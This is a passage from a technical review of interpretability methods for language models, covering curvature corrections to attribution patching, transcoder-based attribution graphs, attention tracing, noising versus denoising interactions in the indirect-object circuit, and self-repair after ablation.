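A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. A score near zero suggests the estimate is accurate, unless the remainder is large. If the score is near 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. In the example M(a) = a², the second derivative is 2, so the score is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. Adding the omitted term, ½ × 2 = 1, gives a corrected estimate of 3, which is exact because a² has no higher-order terms.

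With M(a) = a³, the same patch from 1 to 2 has a true effect of 7. The first-order estimate is 3, and the corrected estimate is 6, an error of 1. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the quadratic term at the start of each. Two steps give 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75, an error of 0.25. In general, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

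The curvature that causes errors in the estimate comes mostly from the layers after the component. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The correlation between the two was only 0.04, so one cannot predict the error from the neuron itself. Correcting the estimate using only the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

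The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. In a test on the model Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang counted an estimate as bad if its error exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. The score worked much better on components outside the bottom quarter by activation change or true effect.

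### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the fact task, it completes a factual statement. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

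| Model and task | First-order | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

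The five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error on the name task in three of the four models. On Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patch was so large that the curvature at its starting point poorly predicted the curvature farther along. On the factual task, most of the error remained in every model.

Some of the remaining error may have a source other than curvature. Integrated gradients, applied to one component at a time, should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. But on the Pythia name task, its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Either the slope varies too unevenly for 35 points to capture, or the estimates differ from the measurements for some other reason.

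The first-order estimate was already fairly accurate for attention heads, with a median error of 4% to 7%, and one correction step reduced that to about 1% or less. For neurons measured before the activation function, the correction reduced the median error from about 35% to between 12% and 16%. When Zhang and Wang measured neurons after the activation function, errors were already small and the correction made little difference.

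First-order estimates were also accurate for sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2. Their correlation with the exact effects was at least 0.9996, and the correction cut the small remaining error by more than 80%. This is encouraging for effect maps built from features, but the test used only one small model, one task, and one output score as the target.

The correction barely changes the overall ranking of components, but it can substantially improve the estimates for individual ones. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and one correction step raised the estimate to 0.40 and the head's rank to 12th.

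Most of these tests changed only one token in the prompt, and none used a model larger than 9 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang also caution that accurate estimates for single components do not show that a circuit is complete or that all its parts are necessary. Scores also vary with the choice of prompts, and no correction for curvature can remove this variation.

### The cost of correction

One can find the quadratic term without building H by differentiating the gradient. For a single component, this takes one forward run and two backward passes, which is more computation than the patched run that would give the exact effect. The correction therefore saves time only if one calculation covers many components.

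Zhang and Wang describe correcting the first-order estimates for all components at once. They include the changes to every component in one calculation and use each component's part of the result as its correction. But each part also includes curvature between components. Suppose M = xy, x and y are both 1, and each patch adds 1 to its variable. Patching x alone changes M by 1, which matches the first-order estimate, but the joint calculation adds ½ and makes the estimate 1.5. For their tests on a circuit benchmark, Zhang and Wang calculated the correction for each edge in isolation, which avoids this problem but requires a separate calculation for each edge.

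The reliability score also contains the quadratic term, so a researcher who has computed the score already has the one-step correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components need a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows how random signs can reduce the mixing. Flipping the sign of each component's change at random and averaging over many repetitions makes the terms between components cancel on average, so they add only noise. The result still covers only the quadratic term, not the remainder.

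Their main method uses a limited number of exact patches to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample of components, chosen to cover the range of estimates, and add the sample's median error to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower on Gemma-2-9B and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B than when they used the same amount of time only to check the largest estimates.

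The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. Reusing errors from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements but increased it by 52% on the name task in one of the two models tested. The increase probably occurred because the exact patches had been run disproportionately on prompts where a component's estimate was large.

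## How does an attribution graph follow an effect through intermediate steps?

An attribution graph shows how a component's effect on an output passes through later components on a single prompt. The total effect alone does not show these intermediate steps. The graph's nodes include the features active on the prompt, and its edges are the direct effects between nodes.

For example, the small language model Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". Patching could show that the word "Dallas" matters, and an attribution graph adds the steps in between. In a joint review by researchers at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass the Texas features.

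### Sparse feature circuits

An earlier kind of graph used the features of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation vector perfectly, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, split each vector into three parts:

activation = sum of active features + constant + error

The method treats the features and the errors as nodes, uses integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on an output score, and keeps the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. It chooses edges in a similar way.

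Marks and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, where a model must follow "The parents" with "are" and not "is". To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they mean-ablated everything outside it and checked how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. When the nodes were neurons instead of features, accounting for half the preference took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours features, because each error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse.

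The edges in these graphs are estimates, because a change in one feature may have to pass through an MLP to reach the next, and an MLP's output does not change in proportion to its input.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, avoided this problem by replacing the MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through a layer of features, few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. Given the MLP's input x, a basic transcoder computes

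z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists the feature activations, and the function f sets most of them to zero. Each feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder vector and writes along its decoder vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of each layer from that one onward.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

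Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Because small errors accumulate from layer to layer, the researchers build a more exact version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study:

1. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. This constant becomes an error node.
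2. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each head reads from each token, at their values in the original run.
3. They also freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream.

The local replacement model reproduces all the original activations and outputs on that prompt, but the two models may respond differently to a change. In the original model, a change can alter the attention patterns, the denominators and the errors, which the local replacement model holds constant.

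### Why the edges add up exactly

After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. Everything between one feature and the next consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

The weight w adds up the contributions of all the routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through the residual stream and the attention heads. It excludes routes through other features, so the edge represents a direct effect.

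A feature's input, meaning its value before the activation function, is the sum of the edges into it, plus a constant if the transcoder has bias terms. If feature y receives 3 from a and 1 from b, its input is 4, and halving a lowers that input to exactly 2.5. Attribution patching can misjudge the effect of such a change because the gradient varies as the activation changes, but here the gradient is constant.

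The result is exact only for the input being traced. Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function that returns its input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. If y has a threshold of 3, lowering its input from 4 to 2.5 changes its activation from 4 to 0.

One backward pass from a target node gives the edges to it from all earlier nodes. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), repeats this for each output and each active feature, or for a chosen subset of them.

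### Influence along all paths

Each edge describes one step. To measure influence over any number of steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights of the edges entering each node to sum to 1. They then calculate one node's influence on another as in a linear network, by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding the products.

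Let A be the matrix of normalised edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has a finite number of nonzero terms because the graph has no loops.

Suppose again that y receives 3 from a and 1 from b. Feature a receives all its input from u, while b receives equal amounts from u and v. After normalisation, the edges into y are ¾ and ¼, the edge from u to a is 1, and the edges into b are ½ each. The influences on y are therefore:

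- from u: ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875
- from v: ¼ × ½ = 0.125

These numbers are shares of y's input, so they don't measure how much y would change if u changed. Doubling the weight of every edge into y would leave them the same. The calculation also ignores signs, so two paths that cancel in the real network both add to the influence.

### Pruning for one output

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first score each node by its influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and keep the highest-scoring nodes that together make up about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by its target node's influence on the output, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98% of that total. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the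 edges.

The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary. The next table gives their results for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
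| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

### From one source to many targets

Researchers usually start at an output and trace back, but the influence matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes. Written as an effect map, the matrix for the example is:

| Source | Influence on a | Influence on b | Influence on y |
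|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| v | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| a | – | 0 | 0.75 |
| b | 0 | – | 0.25 |

The last column shows what influenced y, which is the usual question. The first row shows the one-to-many effects of u, which accounts for all of a's input, half of b's and seven-eighths of y's. In B itself, which has targets as rows, these effects are in the column for u.

Pruning for y removes part of that row. The four influences on y sum to 2, and u and a account for 1.625 of that, or about 81%. Adding b would bring the total to about 94%, which exceeds a 90% threshold, so pruning at that threshold keeps u and a but removes b and v. The pruned graph no longer shows that u influenced b. Suppose u also activates a thousand other features that have no path to y. Their influence on y is zero, so pruning removes them all, and u appears to have only a narrow effect.

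On long prompts, researchers may never compute these edges. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and trace back only from the features that influence it most. A full source-to-target reading needs the unpruned graph, because normalising a target's edges requires knowing all its inputs. With 88 active features per token, computing that graph for a 100-token prompt would take about 8,800 backward passes.

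Choosing the targets in advance, for example from a list of features known to have changed, takes less computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces back from 86 chosen features in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. With an 80% threshold for nodes, the median graph had 310 nodes for features on the model's image side and 493 for features on its text side, because influence on the image side was more concentrated in a few features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies the same kind of graph to linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues list using targets other than output tokens as an open question for the method.

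### Perturbing features in the real model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to check its predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. A source feature's influence on a target had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the target's change relative to its original activation. The test covered pairs of features, not only effects on the output, so it supports reading the matrix from source to target.

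The correlation shows only that larger influences tend to go with larger effects, not that the predicted sizes or signs are right. The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed during perturbations, which they note makes direct effects almost certain to match the predictions. Such a test is therefore informative mainly for effects that pass through other features.

They also made the same perturbations in both models and compared how the changes spread. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and an average squared difference of about 0.4 on a normalised scale. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is less reliable for an early feature's effect on the last layers than for its effect a few layers later. This seriously limits the use of graphs for tracing widespread changes, since an early source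 may affect units throughout the network.

Tests of particular mechanisms have mostly succeeded. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to compute 36 + 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place while keeping the correct tens digit. Similarly, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

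In the Dallas example, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and raised a set of California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This shows that the features can control the answer, but the change was far larger than any normal variation in their activations. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative values to change an output, and typically chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

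Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested an intermediate step directly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B, the largest model they traced, continues it with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting the features for planned words to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct. This effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen also froze the other features, which blocked the intermediate step. Part of the effect therefore passed through those other features, as in the graph. On prompts where the correct article was "a", changing the features for planned words had almost no effect.

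### Tracing attention

Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it can leave out the most important step. In one example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show why the attention heads attend to that word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

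Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for tracing this step. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query vector at the current token and a key vector at the token being read. If we write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

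Here qᵢ and kⱼ are feature activations at the query and key positions, vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head read from a given token. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

In the "Sally" example, the heads that carried the name appeared to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of about 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally." When they froze all other attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. They suggest that other heads normally compensate for those that stop attending to the name.

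The number of possible chains of attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. Some of these connections pass through the model's real MLPs, where effects are not linear, so the edges are no longer exact as they are in transcoder graphs. The method also explains each attention score separately, while the final pattern depends on each token's score relative to those of the other tokens the head could read from.

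### Reconstruction errors and inactive features

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. In the example above, suppose the transcoder had no feature for b, and b's contribution to y became an error node. The measured influence of u on y would fall from 0.875 to 0.75, and v's would fall to zero, even though the network had not changed. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

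The type of transcoder affects both the errors and the number of steps. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input words rather than to errors. On one prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. On another, which asked for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the repeated steps it omits may occur in the original model.

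The graph also leaves out inactive features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote answers such as "I can't answer", and features for well-known people suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so they are missing from the graph even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin". A feature that switches off between two runs appears in only one of their graphs, so tracing the difference between the runs requires both.

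### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compare these graphs to execution traces, which are records of what a program did on one run. They also warn that transcoders can break up structures that span many inputs. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

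Each edge includes a fixed weight that does not depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight, and calculate it by multiplying the source's decoder vectors by the target's encoder vector. Two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together, but then the connection has no effect in practice. Scaling the weights by how often and how strongly the features are active together removes many of these connections. It also hides real inhibition, because a source that reliably suppresses a target is rarely active at the same time as the target.

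### Circuits made of raw neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges part of the case for transcoders, the belief that circuits of neurons are too large to be useful. An MLP first computes a set of internal activations, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had treated entries of the output vector as neurons. Using the internal activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

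Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored the neurons. Like the local replacement model, their method freezes attention patterns, normalisation denominators and part of the MLP's activation function, then takes gradients through the resulting linear model. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost completely removed it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features that performed equally well were no smaller.

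They then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. The automatic search found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, suppressing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

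Neurons belong to the original model, so these graphs need no extra training and have no reconstruction errors. But a fairly complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and the method still treats attention patterns as fixed.

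## Why do single-component effects fail to add up or chain together?

An effect map records what changes when a researcher alters one source at a time. Even in tiny networks, adding the rows for two sources can mispredict what they do together, and combining the effect of A on B with the effect of B on C can mispredict the effect of A on C.

### Two gates

Suppose an output Y depends on two units, u and v, that both equal 1, and ablating a unit sets it to 0. If Y = max(u, v), either unit alone keeps Y at 1, but if Y = uv, both are needed. The table shows how much Y falls after each ablation and a way of dividing the credit, which we explain below.

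| | Y = max(u, v) | Y = uv |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate u alone | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate v alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate both together | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |

Ablating components one at a time misses both causes in the max gate and counts the same effect twice in the product gate. A claim that five components account for 90% of an effect therefore means little if the 90% comes from adding up their individual effects.

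Double counting also occurs in linear networks when one source feeds another. In the four-variable network, a = 2u, b = 3u and c = a + b. When u = 1, setting u to zero lowers c by 5, and setting a to zero lowers it by 2. Setting both to zero lowers c by 5, not 7, because setting u to zero already makes a zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide a joint effect into shares that add up. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) gives the standard formula for n units, which in the notation used here is

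φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [Y(C ∪ {i}) − Y(C)]

Here C runs over every set of units that leaves out i, and Y(C) is the output when only the units in C are active. The formula gives the average change in Y from switching on unit i, taken over all possible orders of switching the units on one at a time. In the max gate, the first unit switched on raises Y to 1 and the second adds nothing, while in the product gate Y rises to 1 only when the second is switched on. Each unit comes first in half the orders, so every share is ½. The shares add up to the correct joint effect, but they are the same for both gates, so they don't show whether losing one unit would break the behaviour.

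Computing exact Shapley values also requires the output for every possible set of units. *Circuit Fingerprints* applies them to the query, key and value inputs of one attention head, which takes only eight combinations. There are about 67 million combinations for 26 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) calls exact values computationally infeasible when there are many features.

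Even a full set of Shapley values may not narrow the sources to a short list. ICNS Hamburg's talk *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks* describes using Shapley values to measure how the nodes of a sparsely connected recurrent network influenced one another. Every node could influence others, often through intermediate nodes, so merely finding that an effect existed was uninformative.

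### Interaction in activation patching

Gates like these help explain why noising and denoising can disagree about which components matter. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference between the two measurements. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the model runs on input r and one component takes the value it has on input m, with 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one. Then:

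denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because it measures only what flows through the component. The noising effect also includes the interaction, which is how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If u is the component and v is the rest of the model, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1 for the max gate and 1 − 0 = 1 for the product gate.

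In a transformer, the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers past every component. Patching a component changes what it adds to the stream but not the earlier outputs that bypass it. Later layers respond to both together. If those layers are nonlinear, part of their response may come from the combination rather than from either one alone.

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

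interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature)

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The largest curvature is the greatest size (spectral norm) of that matrix anywhere in the region. Curvature along the component's own change causes the error in attribution patching, whereas interaction depends on curvature between the component and its bypass. Exact patching therefore removes the first problem but not the second. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the region, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

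To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in several models by each kind of effect. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Names, two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
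| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year, such as "from 1732 to 17…" | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Names, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Names, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree only when the prompts are nearly identical. The problem is often absent from artificial test models. Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformers, so researchers already know the circuits in the resulting models. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair tested, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model.

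### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small performs the name task, also called indirect object identification, in which it should choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

- Three duplicate token heads, two previous token heads and four induction heads detect that "John" appears twice and pass on its position.
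- Four S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push the output away from "Mary".
- Eight backup name mover heads contribute to the output after the name movers have been ablated, though only four of them behave like name movers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect on the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. They made each corrupted prompt by replacing all the names so that none appeared twice. The table shows seven heads with their ranks among all 144. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

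| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |
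| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

L9H6 looks harmful under noising, but denoising it helps the model more than denoising any other head except L9H9. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

Denoising removes the interaction but misses most of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. These heads have almost no effect when restored alone, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for them to detect. Noising places all nine in the top 26, but denoising places only L5H5 there. Making the prompts more similar, so that the corrupted one only swaps the two names, brings the two rankings close to agreement, but noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Close agreement between the rankings does not guarantee that either is complete.

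Groups of heads interact too. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but after the circuit is ablated they lower it by about 1.08, pushing the model towards the wrong name. This reversal occurred on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain it. It also affects faithfulness scores, which depend on ablating everything outside a circuit at once.

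### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large value indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt and on other components, so ranking components by their single effects may miss part of the mechanism. The sign can also suggest a component's role: in this circuit, interactions are negative for the name movers and most of their backups, and positive for the heads that need other heads to have an effect.

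A single head's interaction does not show which other components are involved. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have negative interactions and behave like name movers, but ablating the actual name movers barely changes their effects. L10H2 has a small interaction of −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. L11H2 changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24), even though its interaction is almost zero.

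Testing pairs of heads can also miss a backup. Ablating L9H9 hardly changed the effect of L11H2, but ablating all three name movers together raised L11H2's effect by 0.60. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test them all, but it has far too many larger groups to test. Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers, so they could ablate them as a group and find the backups. They had also sorted the heads by function, which makes the diagnostic easier to interpret here. In an unfamiliar circuit, a researcher would have to guess the groups.

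The effects of ablating MLPs also fail to add up. Ablating the second MLP in GPT-2 small (MLP1) lowered the score on a task of predicting a later year by 0.374, and ablating the third (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLPs as mostly a chain in which each relies on those before it. A chain alone would have made the joint effect smaller than the sum, so these two MLPs must partly duplicate each other's function.

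### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components offset part of the damage from an ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lowered the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

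Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the network does not switch anything on in response to an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then changed these core neurons by controlled amounts and measured the contributions of later units, such as neurons or directions within a head's output. The relationship was roughly a straight line:

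contribution = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the core signal is midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when the signal has the opposite statement's value. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the ordinary run and 1 when λ is 0. An ablation study would record a repair of 3, although the unit followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

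Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at two other doses fairly well. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. They chose the 81 units because the output weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. They also point out that zero ablation gives a different dose on each prompt, which makes the effects hard to compare.

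Other evidence shows components counteracting each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so results from GPT-2 may not show how widespread such compensation is in newer models.

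### Repair in small and large models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair across model sizes on the name task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated heads that copy the correct name, then separated the weakening of heads that suppress that name from the responses of all other components. To test whether these responses mattered, they held the responding heads at their ordinary values. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, where negative numbers mean an improvement.

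| Model | Direct contribution removed | Normal response | Backup heads held fixed | Backup and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model fully recovered, mostly because the suppression heads had less to suppress and so lowered the correct name's score less. The large model lost most of the contribution, though its backup heads made up for some of it. An ablation that seems harmless in a small model may therefore damage a larger one. Gupta and colleagues used only template-based prompts and did not determine why the net response was weaker in the larger models.

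Redundancy can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two attention heads in Pythia-14M that help the model interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating one of them did almost as much damage as ablating both. So when a head's measured effect changes between two checkpoints, the cause may be a change in the rest of the network.

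### Overdetermination and preemption

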